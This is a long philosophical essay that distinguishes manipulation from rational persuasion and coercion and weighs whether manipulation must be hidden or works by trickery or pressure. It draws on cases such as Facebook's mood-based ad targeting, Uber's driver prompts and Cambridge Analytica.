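# Persuasion, manipulation and the moral limits of shaping another person through language

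## What separates persuasion, coercion and manipulation?

In moral philosophy, manipulation is a way of influencing what another person does, thinks or feels. Philosophers usually contrast it with rational persuasion, which works by giving reasons, and with coercion, which works by force or threats, but they have not agreed on a definition. In ordinary speech, the word implies blame. Manipulation matters in practice especially when one person needs another's consent. Many medical ethicists, for example, hold that a patient's consent to treatment is invalid if her doctor manipulated her into giving it. In his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), Robert Noggle counts a 1986 book on informed consent by Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King among the earliest sustained philosophical discussions of manipulation.

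Noggle starts with an example in which Tonya plans to do one thing and Irving wants her to do another. Noggle doesn't specify the plan, but Tonya might want to take a job in another city while Irving wants her to stay. He has given her his reasons without persuading her, and he is unwilling to use force. He could still make her feel guilty for wanting to go, exaggerate the advantages of staying and play down those of leaving, or nag her. He could also make her doubt her own judgement so that she relies on his, or let her know that if she goes he will sulk or stop being her friend.

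Several of these tactics have common English names: the guilt trip, gaslighting (making someone distrust her own judgement) and emotional blackmail (here, the threat to the friendship). Noggle thinks each could reasonably count as manipulation, though he allows that the details might change the verdict. For example, if Tonya were planning something seriously immoral, perhaps she ought to feel guilty, and Irving might not be manipulating her by making her feel that way.

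### Reasons, threats and what lies between

Rational persuasion here means influencing someone by offering reasons or evidence that she can assess and reject. Patrick Todd (2013), in *Manipulation*, gives the example of Rick, a charity worker who asks Valerie for a donation by pointing out the moral reasons he thinks she has to help people in need. Rick relies on her rational capacities. Moti Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, describes these as the abilities to revise beliefs by the basic rules of logic, to weigh options against one's beliefs and values, to adjust those beliefs and values in response to new information, and to act on the resulting judgement. Valerie can reject Rick's appeal at any of these points, for example by doubting his facts or deciding that her money would do more good elsewhere.

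Todd compares Rick with a robber, Cody, who tells Valerie "your money or your life". Coercion means getting someone to act by force, or by a threat that leaves no acceptable alternative. Maximilian Kiener, in *Coercion*, divides it into physical coercion, as when someone pushes another person to the floor or locks him up, and volitional coercion, in which the victim acts to avoid a harm. The word "acceptable" is needed because, as Cass Sunstein points out in *Manipulation*, people under coercion still have alternatives, such as paying the fine, going to jail or trying to flee.

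What counts as a threat is not always clear. A threat is a proposal to make someone worse off if she refuses, and an offer is a proposal to make her better off if she agrees, so the distinction depends on the baseline used for comparison. Kiener retells a case from Robert Nozick, whose 1969 article remains the most important modern work on coercion. A slave owner who beats his slave every morning says one day that he will skip tomorrow's beating if and only if the slave does a certain thing. The proposal is an offer if the baseline is what normally happens, but a threat if the baseline is what morality requires.

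Irving's warning about the friendship is a similarly awkward case. Tonya would end up worse off than she now expects to be, but it is not obvious that he owes her his company, and most adults can bear to lose a friend who sulks. So this is probably not coercion. The answer might change if she stood to lose more. Kiener reports an ongoing debate over whether social and moral pressure can coerce someone into giving a kidney to a relative.

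Irving's other tactics are less like Cody's, but they are not much like Rick's either. Nagging gives Tonya no reason she has not already heard. Exaggeration resembles giving reasons, but it misstates their weight, so the choice she assesses is not the one she faces. Making her doubt her judgement undermines the capacity that Rick relied on. Someone who had only the words "persuasion" and "coercion" would have to class Irving with either the charity worker or the robber, and neither seems right, so a third category is needed. Saying that manipulation is neither rational persuasion nor coercion narrows it down but does not define it. People disagree about whether manipulative tactics share concealment, trickery, pressure, some interference with reasons or nothing at all.

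Perhaps they all violate Tonya's autonomy. Autonomy means governing one's life by one's own values and judgements. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) distinguishes two kinds of condition that philosophers place on it. Competency conditions concern abilities such as rational thought and self-control. Authenticity conditions concern whether a person's desires and values are really her own, which many theorists test by asking whether she endorses them on reflection. Autonomy can also be local or global. An addicted smoker may run her life well but have no control over her smoking. Similarly, Tonya may be an autonomous person who did not decide autonomously about the job.

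Defining manipulation as influence that undermines autonomy risks circularity, because the same encyclopedia entry lists independence from manipulation by others as one of the two components of self-rule. Anyone who uses this definition needs a further account of what Irving does to Tonya's thinking.

### What manipulation is, and whether it is wrong

Sunstein gives the example of a father who wants his adult child to visit him in a remote part of California. He reminds the child that he raised them for all those years, that it was not always much fun, and that he may not live much longer. Noggle distinguishes the identification question, whether this is manipulation, from the evaluation question, whether the father does wrong in saying it. The answer can be yes to one and no to the other. Perhaps the father is manipulating his child through guilt, but his loneliness may make that permissible.

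Sunstein deliberately separates the question of what manipulation is from the question of whether it is wrong. He argues that a manipulative act might be good, as when someone manipulates a spouse to reduce a serious risk to her health, so it makes sense to define manipulation before judging it. The rival view holds that "manipulative", like "cruel" or "generous", has a moral judgment built into its meaning. The way people talk gives this view some support. But if it were right, we would have to know whether a father had done wrong before we could tell whether he was manipulating his child, and calling him manipulative could no longer be a reason for blaming him.

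Separating the questions also leaves room for answers between "always forbidden" and "harmless". Many philosophers think that manipulation is pro tanto wrong, meaning that there is always some reason against it, though stronger reasons may justify it. They disagree about why it is wrong even to that extent.

What manipulation is and whether it is wrong are distinct questions, but an answer to one limits the answers available to the other. Suppose someone defines manipulation as every influence that is neither rational persuasion nor coercion, and adds that it is always wrong. Then a man who wears a good suit to impress a job interview panel is wrongly manipulating them. He isn't forcing them, and he isn't giving them much of a reason either, since his clothes on one morning are poor evidence of what he is like at work from day to day. The same argument would condemn a frightening picture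 on a cigarette packet if it gave smokers no new information, and perhaps even an appeal to imagine how you would feel if somebody did that to you. As Noggle observes, rational persuasion would be the only legitimate influence left, and few people would accept that.

So we have to revise either the definition or the ban, and philosophers disagree about which. Todd would narrow the definition. His test case is a man who wears cologne on a date, hoping that his companion will feel attracted to him without thinking about why. Todd suspects that we hesitate to call this manipulation because it requires no special knowledge of the other person, or because anyone who agrees to a date knows that people do such things. Neither reason looks sufficient. Nagging can be manipulative without much insight into its target, and a customer who knows that salesmen flatter can still be manipulated by flattery.

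By contrast, Shlomo Cohen (2025) argues that manipulation, though often morally bad, is not inherently so. According to Noggle, Cohen's concept is broad enough to include the small non-rational ways people calm one another's insecurities and get through awkward moments. If the concept is that broad, it is hard to believe that manipulation is inherently bad, but we still need to explain what separates the bad cases from the innocent ones. Two writers who seem to disagree about whether manipulation is always wrong may therefore only be defining it differently, so it helps to check a writer's definition before weighing the verdict.

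### Single decisions and the forming of a person

Irving wants only that Tonya not take the job, but much influence aims to change more than a single decision. In *Is All Formative Influence Immoral?*, John Tillson (2018) distinguishes behavioural influence, which affects what people do, from formative influence, which affects the beliefs, desires and other dispositions they act from. Schools aim at both. A teacher who gets a class to sit down and listen is influencing behaviour, usually so that formative influence can follow. In what follows, formative influence means influence on the values, character or self-understanding that guide a person's later choices. Tillson does not confine it to childhood, since trying to reform an adult also means trying to influence them in this way.

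A single conversation can change both a person's immediate decision and how she makes later ones. If Irving nags Tonya into staying, he has changed one decision, and she may well come to resent it. If he also teaches her to distrust her own judgement, he has changed how she will make later decisions. Noggle notes that gaslighting may leave its target more vulnerable to further manipulation.

Formative influence is also harder to judge, because it changes the values a person chooses by. When Tonya makes a single decision, her values stay the same, so one can ask whether she chose according to them. But a person may approve of her upbringing by standards that it gave her, and it is not clear how much her approval proves.

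Adults also cannot avoid the problem by leaving children alone. Tillson finds it unclear what a policy of non-influence would look like, because children whom nobody raised would be feral at best and dead at worst. He does not think this settles the ethics. One might still hold that adults should influence children as little as they can, or that they should never set out to shape a child and should tolerate doing so only as a by-product of other aims.

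The person being influenced is often a developing person, meaning someone whose values, judgement or sense of self are still taking shape. Usually this is a child or an adolescent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Childhood*, philosophers typically doubt that children under ten have any capacity for autonomy. Some argue that young children do not care stably about anything, others that they lack experience or are too poor at critical reflection. Amy Mullin proposes a lower standard, which requires some control of impulses, stable care about some things, an ability to connect one's goals with one's actions, and some confidence of success. By that standard, a child can be autonomous in one part of her life and not in another, and her attachment to her parents can be a source of autonomy. Mullin's standard seems closer to ordinary experience. A seven-year-old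 who has looked after the same rabbit for two years cares about it stably, even if she is unable to make some decisions about her schooling.

Adults can also be developing persons for a time. Gabriel De Marco and Cyr mention in *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1* that some new parents and religious converts report radical changes that they neither foresaw nor controlled.

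### Global manipulation

De Marco and Cyr's own subject is manipulation in a different sense. In debates about free will, "manipulation" usually means reprogramming a person's whole mind, by brain surgery, supernatural power or intensive brainwashing. Noggle calls this global manipulation, to distinguish it from the ordinary kind that Irving practises.

The philosopher Alfred Mele describes a typical case. Chuck enjoys killing people, and when he was younger he freely set out to become wholehearted about his cruelty. Sally is among the kindest people on earth. While she sleeps, a team of psychologists erases her values and implants Chuck's, leaving her memory intact. She wakes wanting to kill a neighbour. The desire surprises her, but on reflection she finds that it fits everything she now values, and she kills him that afternoon. Many people judge that Chuck is responsible for his killings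 and that Sally is not responsible for hers, although their values are much the same when they act.

Philosophers use such cases mainly to argue about determinism, the thesis that the past and the laws of nature leave only one possible future. De Marco and Cyr set out the argument in three steps: the manipulated person is neither free nor responsible; she does not differ in any relevant way from an ordinary person in a deterministic world; therefore, ordinary people in such a world are neither free nor responsible. Defenders of free will reply either that a victim like Sally is responsible after all, or that she does differ from ordinary people in some relevant way.

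Everyday manipulation differs from this in scale, but also in how it works and in the relationship between the people involved. Sally's psychologists never engage her in thought, whereas Irving needs Tonya to think, feel and then decide for herself in the way he wants. Gorin gives the example of a politician who quotes Scripture he does not believe in. His plan works only because religious voters reason from the quotations to the conclusion that he is like them. Todd remarks that scientists who steered a man through a chip in his brain would certainly be manipulating him, but that it would sound odd to call them manipulative, because they have no personal dealings with him. The word does suit Irving, who is supposed to be Tonya's friend.

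One question from the free will debate does bear on formative influence, which is whether it matters where a person's values came from. Harry Frankfurt held that how autonomously someone acts depends on her state of mind when she acts, not on how she came to be in it. Other theorists of autonomy think her history matters too. If Frankfurt is right, an adult who is wholehearted about her values has no grounds to complain that her upbringing made her less autonomous, however her parents raised her.

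Some real cases fall between Irving's tactics and Sally's night. In *Unlearning Agency*, Joseph Metz describes a process, prominent in cults, that undermines or destroys a person's sense of self and competence as an agent. Several men in the Heaven's Gate cult volunteered to castrate themselves, in line with its beliefs. Members who harm themselves in this way say that they are doing what they want.

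## Must manipulation be hidden?

Manipulative tactics might have concealment in common. Irving could hardly make Tonya distrust her own judgement if she saw what he was doing. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, who study the ethics of information technology, define manipulation as hidden influence in two papers from 2019, *Online Manipulation* and *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*. On their view, an influence that the target can see for what it is isn't manipulation, however unpleasant it may be.

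### Taking hold of the controls

Susser and colleagues distinguish between influencing a decision by changing a person's options and by changing how she understands them. For example, the manager of a car dealership might want her sales staff to work later. She can argue that customers shop late on long summer evenings, so the staff would earn more commission, or she can offer overtime pay. Susser and colleagues count both as persuasion, because the staff can see what she is doing and can refuse. This is a little wider than persuasion by reasons and evidence alone, since it includes incentives. If she threatens their jobs or points a gun at them, she coerces them.

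Even so, coercion leaves the ability to decide intact. The threat works only because the staff understand it, and afterwards they can explain why they stayed late. A few people defy threats, as some Germans did when they refused to give up their Jewish neighbours to the Nazis. A manipulated person, by contrast, does not fully understand why she acted as she did, because someone else was steering her. The paper describes coerced people as feeling used and manipulated people as feeling played.

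They support this with two cases about a person who loves martinis but ought not to drink. In the first, her friends don't want to drink alone, so they parade fine martinis in front of her until she has one. They have led her to a worse decision, but they have not manipulated her, because she knew what they were doing and could take it into account. In the second, different friends know that she worries about her weight, so they post articles about the calories in alcohol where she is likely to see them. She decides not to drink and agrees that this is the better choice, but Susser and colleagues say that these friends did manipulate her.

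The second verdict is harder to accept. The articles are accurate and concern something she cares about, and she can assess and reject them. Apart from the friends' silence about their plan, this looks like rational persuasion. Susser and colleagues say that she acted on someone else's reasons, but the worry about her weight was already hers. The only thing she didn't know was why she was seeing the articles, and that did not obviously make the decision less her own.

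### What "hidden" requires

According to Susser and colleagues, an influence is hidden if the target is not consciously aware of it and could not easily become aware of it by trying to work out what was affecting her decision. Cass Sunstein had objected that nobody knows everything that affects her decisions. When a government puts frightening pictures on cigarette packets, must it also explain the psychology that makes them work?

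Susser and colleagues reply that people need only reliable assumptions about how others are influencing them. A smoker can guess that health officials want to put her off smoking, partly by informing her and partly by frightening her, so their influence isn't hidden from her. But if the alcohol lobby had paid the officials to print the pictures, hoping to move people from smoking to drinking, the influence would have been hidden, even though the pictures and her fear would have been the same. So an influence can be hidden because the target is wrong about who is behind it and why, even if she understands how it works.

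They add that the hiding must be intentional, since people expect some causes of their choices to escape notice but don't expect secret meddling. They also treat manipulation as a success concept, like deception. A lie is still a lie if nobody believes it, but someone has been deceived only if that person ends up with a false belief. Success is often hard to establish, so they mostly discuss "manipulative practices", meaning strategies that a reasonable person should expect to result in manipulation.

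These practices typically exploit a vulnerability, something that makes a person's decisions easy to steer. It may be a bias that nearly everyone shares, such as giving too much weight to whatever comes easily to mind. It may also be personal, as when someone knows their partner still feels guilty about something from last week and mentions it in passing during an unrelated argument to wear down the partner's resolve.

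The two papers differ on whether exploitation is essential to manipulation. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* includes it in the definition, whereas *Online Manipulation* treats it as the usual means and hiddenness as the only strictly necessary condition. Suppose a father leaves a novel on the stairs, hoping his daughter will pick it up and think she discovered it herself. He is hiding an influence on her, but it is hard to name a weakness he exploits. He manipulates her if hiddenness is enough, but not if exploitation is also required, and the stricter definition seems better here.

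### Why concealment would damage autonomy

Susser and colleagues think that hidden influence damages both parts of autonomy, the competence to decide and the authenticity of one's motives. The target deliberates without knowing that someone has arranged her situation to produce a certain result. She may then pursue an end she did not choose, or act for reasons she has had no chance to endorse. On their account, a person can act autonomously without reflecting on every step, as long as she could roughly explain her reasons and stand by them if she stopped to ask herself why she acted.

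The damage manipulation does doesn't depend on the outcome. They imagine someone who has fought a bad habit all his life and finds one day that it has gone. He would be glad, but also confused and suspicious. Someone secretly steered towards better food and more exercise is in a similar position, because he doesn't know why he has changed. *Online Manipulation* adds that manipulation can do this damage even if the target would have made the same choice anyway. They don't conclude that manipulation is always wrong, because the benefit might outweigh the harm if it were the only way to save someone's life.

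### Three cases

In May 2017 an Australian newspaper reported on a leaked Facebook strategy document. According to the report, the company could tell in real time, from posts, pictures and other activity, when young people felt "stressed", "useless" or "a failure", and advertisers could reach users as young as fourteen at such moments. Facebook called the report misleading and said that the analysis was meant to help marketers understand how people express themselves, but it did not deny that someone could use it to target advertisements. Susser and colleagues have no doubt that the practice is manipulative, and question only whether Facebook engaged in it. A girl who sees an advertisement for skin cream knows that a company wants her money, but she probably doesn't know that the advertisement has appeared now because she feels worthless.

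Uber is a more mixed case. The company treats its drivers as independent contractors, so it cannot order them to work longer. Its maps coloured areas by demand but mixed current demand with predictions, so a driver might travel towards higher fares that never came. Susser and colleagues call this clearly manipulative. When drivers tried to log off, the app might tell them that they were $10 short of making $330. It also lined up the next ride before the current one ended. Susser and colleagues conclude that neither the message nor the queueing is clearly manipulative, because drivers probably understand what is going on and feel pressured but not tricked. They would worry if the app secretly timed its messages to the days when a driver's bills were due.

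Whether the $330 message is manipulative depends on how much a driver has to understand about it. He knows that Uber wants him on the road, but he may not know that the target is arbitrary, or that the company is relying on people's dislike of stopping short of a goal. On this account, his rough knowledge is enough to keep the message from being hidden. Teenagers also know roughly what advertisers are after, so the difference must be that they don't expect anyone to track their moods. But if every teenager came to assume that apps do this, the same advertisement would no longer be hidden, and on this account it would stop being manipulative even though the company had changed nothing.

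Susser and colleagues also mention that Uber employees took on female personas in messages to drivers, most of whom are men, because research suggested the drivers would respond better. They don't judge this practice, but by their own criteria it looks at least as manipulative as the maps.

The political consultancy Cambridge Analytica obtained its data through a personality quiz on Facebook. A few hundred thousand American voters were paid a few dollars each to take the quiz, and the app also collected data from their friends' accounts, possibly 87 million in all. The company claimed to have profiles of about 220 million voters, and its chief executive described rating people on traits such as openness and neuroticism to fit messages to them. One of its founders, later a whistleblower, said the aim was to target people's "inner demons". A candidate who talks to dairy farmers about milk prices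 also fits his message to his audience, but the farmers can see him doing it. Voters had little chance of knowing that an advertisement was tailored to them, or how.

Susser and colleagues call this practice manipulative too. They are less convincing when they say it seems incontrovertible that Cambridge Analytica's methods worked to some degree, because the experiment they cite measured clicks and conversions, such as purchases, rather than votes. They hold that manipulation requires success, so on their view it remains uncertain how many voters the company manipulated.

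### What digital technology changes

In 1978 the philosopher Joel Rudinow remarked that few people know others well enough to play on their weaknesses, because people hide them, even from themselves. Susser and colleagues argue that digital surveillance has removed this limit, since people now reveal their fears, habits and money troubles by using their phones. Unlike a billboard, which reaches people only when they pass it, an app can also use this information to message its users when they are most likely to give in.

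Susser, in *Invisible Influence*, develops this point with the cafeteria from Richard Thaler and Sunstein's book on nudges. A nudge steers choice by changing how options are presented, without forbidding any of them or changing incentives much. In their example, the cafeteria puts healthier food at eye level. Susser asks what would happen if the cafeteria were arranged differently for every person who walked in. That would be difficult with real shelves, but websites and apps do it routinely. He calls such settings adaptive choice architectures. Customers in a cafeteria can see that they all face the same shelves, but someone alone with a phone has nothing to compare her screen with.

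One of his examples is Garmin Connect, an app that works with fitness trackers. When a user had walked less than usual, the app showed a graph of the decline beside a list of healthy work habits, one of which was really an advertisement for a $40 sleep programme. The app used the drop in walking to time the sales pitch, which it disguised as health advice.

Susser also argues that familiar technology becomes invisible. People attend to what a phone shows them and forget the device, as they forget the glasses they are looking through. This is true, but it doesn't show that the influence is hidden. A driver reading Uber's message about the $330 notices the message, though he isn't thinking about his screen. The arguments from surveillance and personal tailoring are stronger, because they concern facts a user would have to know to understand why she is seeing something.

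### Hidden influence or hidden intention?

One of the conditions for manipulation that the political theorist Alan Ware set out in *The Concept of Manipulation* (1981) is that the target either does not know or does not understand how the other person affects her choices. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alan Strudler proposed in 2005 that it is enough for manipulation if someone changes a person's behaviour through a chain of events that works only because she is unaware of it.

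Strudler's wording suggests a useful test: whether the influence would still have worked if the target had known about it. The calorie articles might have worked just as well if the friends had handed them over openly. An advertisement probably would not work if the girl it targeted knew she had been picked because she felt worthless. But Strudler offers only a sufficient condition, so the friends are not proved innocent even if the articles would have worked openly, and he leaves room for manipulation in the open.

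Other philosophers say that the manipulator's intention must be hidden. Radim Bělohrad (2019), in *The Nature and Moral Status of Manipulation*, argues that manipulation essentially involves deceiving someone about what one is trying to do. Othello knows that Iago is giving him advice, but he thinks it comes from a friend. Bělohrad thinks the deception need only be attempted, just as a lie is still a lie if nobody believes it. Gregory Whitfield (2020) holds that manipulation requires methods that obscure the manipulator's intentions and make them deniable.

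This helps with influences that the target notices but misreads, though not much with nagging. According to the encyclopedia, a teenager who nags his parents for a new phone has an entirely transparent aim, and it is not clear that his nagging would work only if he could plausibly deny it.

Bělohrad allows that a target may see through a manipulator, but asks whether the manipulator could ever state his intentions outright. Shlomo Cohen (2023), in *Are All Deceptions Manipulative or All Manipulations Deceptive?*, thinks this is the wrong test. He describes a mother who asks her daughter how she can do this to her after all the hardship of raising her. The daughter sees exactly what her mother is doing and feels guilty anyway. If the mother merely announced that she could make her daughter feel guilty, she would leave out the behaviour that produces the guilt. Cohen adds that some influences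 work even when fully announced, since there is growing evidence that placebo pills can work on patients who know what they are. The mother is the better example, because it seems odd to say that a doctor manipulates a patient by giving her a placebo and telling her so.

### Open manipulation and unnoticed help

Michael Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, collects several cases of open manipulation to challenge Susser and colleagues' view that manipulation must be hidden. In one, from Anne Barnhill, Janice has booked a trip to New York, and her father tells her repeatedly over a weekend that he and her mother will be sick with fear if she goes. She feels so guilty that she cancels. In one of Klenk's own cases, Zaire, an expert in online targeting, is approaching thirty and starts seeing advertisements for baby products. She knows why they have appeared and tries to ignore them, but begins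 to doubt her decision not to have children.

Susser and colleagues suspect that in most such cases the influencer is trying to hide his strategy and failing. That may be true of some guilt trips, but it is hardly true of a teenager who nags for a phone. In *Online Manipulation*, they reply instead that a target who cannot resist an open influence has been coerced, while one who can resist it but doesn't has merely acted on bad reasons.

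Cohen uses two examples to show how implausible it is to treat open manipulation as coercion. In the first, a wife seduces her husband to keep him at home. He realises what she is doing and pretends that he wants to go out so that she will carry on. She realises this and plays along. It would be strange to say that they are coercing each other. In the second, drug companies send attractive sales representatives to doctors, who know why the representatives have come. The companies presumably keep paying for this because it works. If it were coercion, the doctors would not be to blame for what they prescribe.

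The remaining claim, that the target has acted on bad reasons, is hard to reconcile with the broad notion of persuasion. If Tonya gives up the job because she wants Irving to stop nagging, he has offered her peace as a resistible incentive. His nagging then falls into the same category as the manager's overtime pay, which Susser and colleagues treat as respectful influence. They could object to nagging for some other reason, as they do to Uber's automatic queueing, but they would then be changing what most people mean by manipulation, and they would still need to explain what is wrong with Irving's conduct.

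Klenk also objects that, on Susser and colleagues' account, a salesman who secretly plays on a buyer's pride has not manipulated her if she sees through him. Klenk thinks whether someone manipulates should depend on what that person does, and he worries that the account makes victims partly responsible and encourages governments to educate the public instead of restraining manipulators. This objection is less persuasive than his cases. A swindler fails to deceive a target who sees through him, but it does not follow that the people he does fool are to blame. Susser and colleagues can still criticise the salesman's failed attempt as a manipulative practice.

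Klenk argues that hiddenness is not sufficient for manipulation, using the example of a nurse who assists in an operation. The patient does not notice what the nurse does to him, but the nurse isn't manipulating him. Susser and colleagues can answer this easily, because the nurse is not trying to conceal anything and is not influencing a decision. The father who leaves the novel on the stairs is a more difficult case for them, since he is trying to conceal something and is influencing a decision.

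Klenk admits that giving up hiddenness means losing a clear line between manipulation and coercion. He instead defines manipulation by the influencer's lack of care about whether the influence shows people their reasons. Other philosophers define it by trickery or pressure. Still, cases of open manipulation are too ordinary to dismiss, and hiddenness is probably better understood as one common way of manipulating people than as a feature of all manipulation.

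### What disclosure would cure

If Susser and colleagues were right, telling the target enough would end the manipulation. They say that she would need to know who is trying to influence her, by what means and why, so a bare warning that someone is trying would not be enough. Privacy notices seldom achieve this, because short ones leave out what matters and long ones overwhelm the reader. The insecure teenager would learn very little from a general statement that a company personalises its advertisements, but a good deal from a line under the advertisement saying that she was seeing it because she had seemed unhappy that evening.

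Suppose she read that line and bought the skin cream anyway. On the hidden-influence account, nobody has manipulated her, because the influence was disclosed, but the company is still exploiting her unhappiness to make money. Disclosure helps even less against pressure, since Tonya gains nothing if Irving announces that he is about to nag her.

Susser wants designers to make their systems less seamless at times, so that users notice the influence, and he wants firms to disclose both their purposes and their methods. He also wants a strict duty of care requiring firms to build systems that advance their users' interests, because firms have strong incentives to do otherwise and hidden influence is hard to detect.

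Whether disclosure works also depends on what the target can understand, which matters especially with children. Adults recognise an influence by drawing on assumptions they have learned from experience, so they can guess at once why a cartoon tiger is recommending a breakfast cereal. A four-year-old may not realise that anyone is trying to sell her something, and a label won't help if she can't understand it.

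## Does manipulation work by trickery, by pressure or by interfering with reasons?

Iago hides his aim from Othello, while a teenager who nags for a phone is open about wanting one. If both are manipulators, they must share something other than a hidden aim. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Noggle sorts most of the rival definitions into three groups, which treat manipulation as trickery, as pressure, or as bypassing or damaging the target's reasoning. Each fits some of Irving's tactics well and others badly.

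### Trickery

*Manipulative Actions* (Noggle, 1996) begins with eight dissimilar cases that Noggle took to be manipulation. In one, a swindler poses as a policeman. In another, a man sulks until his friend gives in. In a third, Satan reminds Christ, who is fasting, that he could turn stones into bread. In a fourth, the psychologist B. F. Skinner's students reportedly paid attention only when he stepped towards the door, and soon had him lecturing from the hallway. Several of the cases involve no lie, but Noggle thought that in all of them someone tries to lead another person astray.

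Noggle compares the manipulator to someone adjusting levers in another person's mind. The levers are belief, desire and emotion, and each has an ideal setting. Beliefs should be true, and a person making a decision should attend to the ones that bear on it. Her desires should follow her view of what she has most reason to do. Her emotions should fit the facts and draw her attention to what matters. He defines manipulative action as "the attempt to get someone's beliefs, desires, or emotions to violate these norms".

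Iago is the strongest example for this definition. He plants suspicions, lets Othello take a misplaced handkerchief as evidence, and inflames a jealousy that only a false belief could justify. The definition also covers more ordinary cases. Jack and Jill are arguing about whose family to visit over the holidays, and Jill is afraid of layoffs at work. If Jack mentions the layoffs to make her too anxious to stand up to him, he manipulates her, even though what he says is true.

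Claudia Mills had proposed a narrower account in 1995, in which a manipulator offers "bad reasons, disguised as good, or faulty arguments, disguised as sound", and knows that they are bad. This leaves out people who offer no reasons at all, such as Skinner's students. Gorin adds in *Reasons and the Wrongness of Manipulation* that a manipulator can also use good reasons. He imagines someone who plans to tell a woman an outrageous lie in two months and spends those months giving her sensible advice and sound arguments so that she will trust him. If she later read about the plan in his journal, she would probably feel that he had been manipulating her all along, even if one could argue that he had only been preparing to.

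In *You're Too Smart to Be Manipulated By This Paper*, Barnhill accepts most of Noggle's definition but thinks it covers too much. She invents two scenes about President George W. Bush. In one, Vice President Dick Cheney flatters Bush's image of himself as a tough man who makes hard decisions. In the other, the political adviser Karl Rove tells Bush that looking tough will get him re-elected. Bush approves the same policies in both scenes, including the invasion of Iraq. Rove makes Bush more self-interested than anyone deciding about a war should be, so Bush falls short of an ideal, but Barnhill thinks Rove is only advising him.

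She can't exclude all influence that benefits the target, because a nurse who flirts with a stubborn patient until he takes his heart medicine manipulates him. So she requires that the target fall short "in ways typically not in her self-interest", or in ways unlikely to serve it in the present context. The nurse's flirting meets the first condition because doing things in response to flirting isn't usually good for people, even though it helps this patient.

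This gives the answer Barnhill wants about Rove, but a simpler explanation may be that Rove tells Bush something relevant to Bush's own aims, which Bush can assess and reject. The added condition is also awkward when someone plays on a man's greed until he cheats his sister out of her inheritance. If greed of that kind usually serves a person's interests, and serves his here, Barnhill would have to say that nobody manipulated him.

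### Whose standards decide?

A mother who makes her son feel guilty about moving out will not think she is leading him astray if she believes he ought to feel guilty. On Noggle's definition, whether she manipulates him depends on whose standards determine if the guilt is misplaced, which could be hers, her son's or some objective standard.

Noggle judges whether an act is manipulative by the influencer's own standards. Lying works the same way, since a man who says what he believes to be false has lied even if it turns out to be true. Using the influencer's standards also lets people tell when they are manipulating someone, which they need to be able to do if we are going to ask them not to. Noggle accepts that a sincere racist who stirs up racial fear is therefore not manipulating anyone, though what he does may be even worse. Noggle takes the same view of children who sulk because they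 really believe their wishes matter more than other people's.

Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, finds the results of Noggle's definition hard to accept. He describes a racist school principal who talks down to a student from an oppressed group to make her afraid and stop her thinking clearly. Under Noggle's definition, the principal is not manipulating her, because he sincerely believes that she ought to be that way. But if he taught her something out of professional habit, he would be manipulating her, because he thinks she is better off uneducated. Werner also describes Egon, who is convinced that other people are in their ideal state when they serve his interests. Under the same definition, Egon could deceive people and play on their feelings all day without manipulating anybody.

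Noggle could answer that a lapse into habit is not an attempt to lead anyone astray. That may answer the case of the principal's good day, but not Egon's. It seems perverse that a more selfish view of others should make people less capable of manipulation.

Werner also argues that the definition gives too little guidance to someone who wants to avoid manipulating people. To work out what would be ideal for her son, the mother might imagine being in his position. If she keeps her own values, she ignores how he differs from her, but if she adopts his, she is no longer using her own standards.

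Jason Hanna prefers objective standards, on which the mother might manipulate her son without realising it. Werner objects that she might then be manipulating him even if, after careful reflection, they both sincerely believed that the change in him was for the better. There may also be no objective fact about how guilty a son should feel. But the son's own standards don't work as a test either. Someone irrationally prone to guilt may think he deserves to feel it, so a person who exploits this tendency does not move him away from his own ideal.

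Noggle later suggested using the influencer's standards to judge individuals and objective standards to judge public policies. A similar division seems sensible within families too. The mother's beliefs matter a great deal to whether she deserves blame, but they do not determine whether she has led her son astray.

### Pressure

Trickery is a poor description of nagging, or of Irving's threat to sulk. In their book on informed consent, Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King consider a doctor who lets a patient know that he will be upset if the patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced he needs it, but he takes it to stay on good terms with the doctor. He could have refused, though the doctor has made himself "awkward and difficult to resist". Faden and her co-authors place such cases between persuasion and coercion, and call them manipulation.

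Peer pressure is the best example for the view that manipulation works by pressure. Teenagers who want a friend to smoke don't need to deceive him if they can make refusing unpleasant enough. Iago is the hardest case for this view, because he puts no pressure on Othello. Most writers on manipulative pressure would accept this, since they claim only that some manipulation works by pressure.

The idea of a scale running from persuasion through manipulation to coercion also has a problem, because influences further along it aren't always harder to resist. Cohen (2025), in *An Elusive Concept*, imagines a gang member who threatens to beat you up unless you hand over your shoes, and a rich man who likes toying with people and offers you a million dollars for them. You might well find the million harder to resist, but only the gang member coerces you. Persuasion can also put more pressure on you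 than manipulation. A surgeon who tells you truthfully that you will die without an operation may leave you feeling that you have less choice than a friend who sulks does.

Some kinds of pressure do not look like manipulation, even when they are mild. In one of Barnhill's cases, you and a stranger grab the same coat at a clearance sale, and he glares at you and says you'll be sorry if you don't let go. You don't believe he would hurt you, but you let go. Barnhill calls this intimidation, because the stranger simply overpowers your will. The doctor who lets his displeasure show may be closer to this stranger than Faden and her co-authors suppose.

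### One thing or two?

Joel Rudinow had already combined trickery and pressure in 1978. He first proposed that a manipulator influences someone "by means of deception or pressure or by playing on a supposed weakness". He then decided that pressure is manipulative only when directed at a weakness that will make the target unable to resist, so his final version mentions only deception and playing on a supposed weakness.

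This view covers both Iago and the teenagers, but it doesn't explain why we call both cases manipulation. It also relies heavily on the idea of a weakness. Barnhill remarks that a guilt trip may play only on a person's tender heart. If that is a weakness, anyone who asks for help by telling a sad but true story could be accused of manipulation.

In *Pressure, trickery, and a unified account of manipulation*, Noggle tries to say what trickery and pressure have in common. He argues that manipulative pressure works only if the target acts akratically, meaning that weakness of will leads her to act against her own judgement of what is best. In 2025 he developed this into what he calls the Mistake Account, which holds that manipulation works by inducing a mistake. Trickery induces a faulty belief, emotion or other state of mind, while pressure induces a faulty choice.

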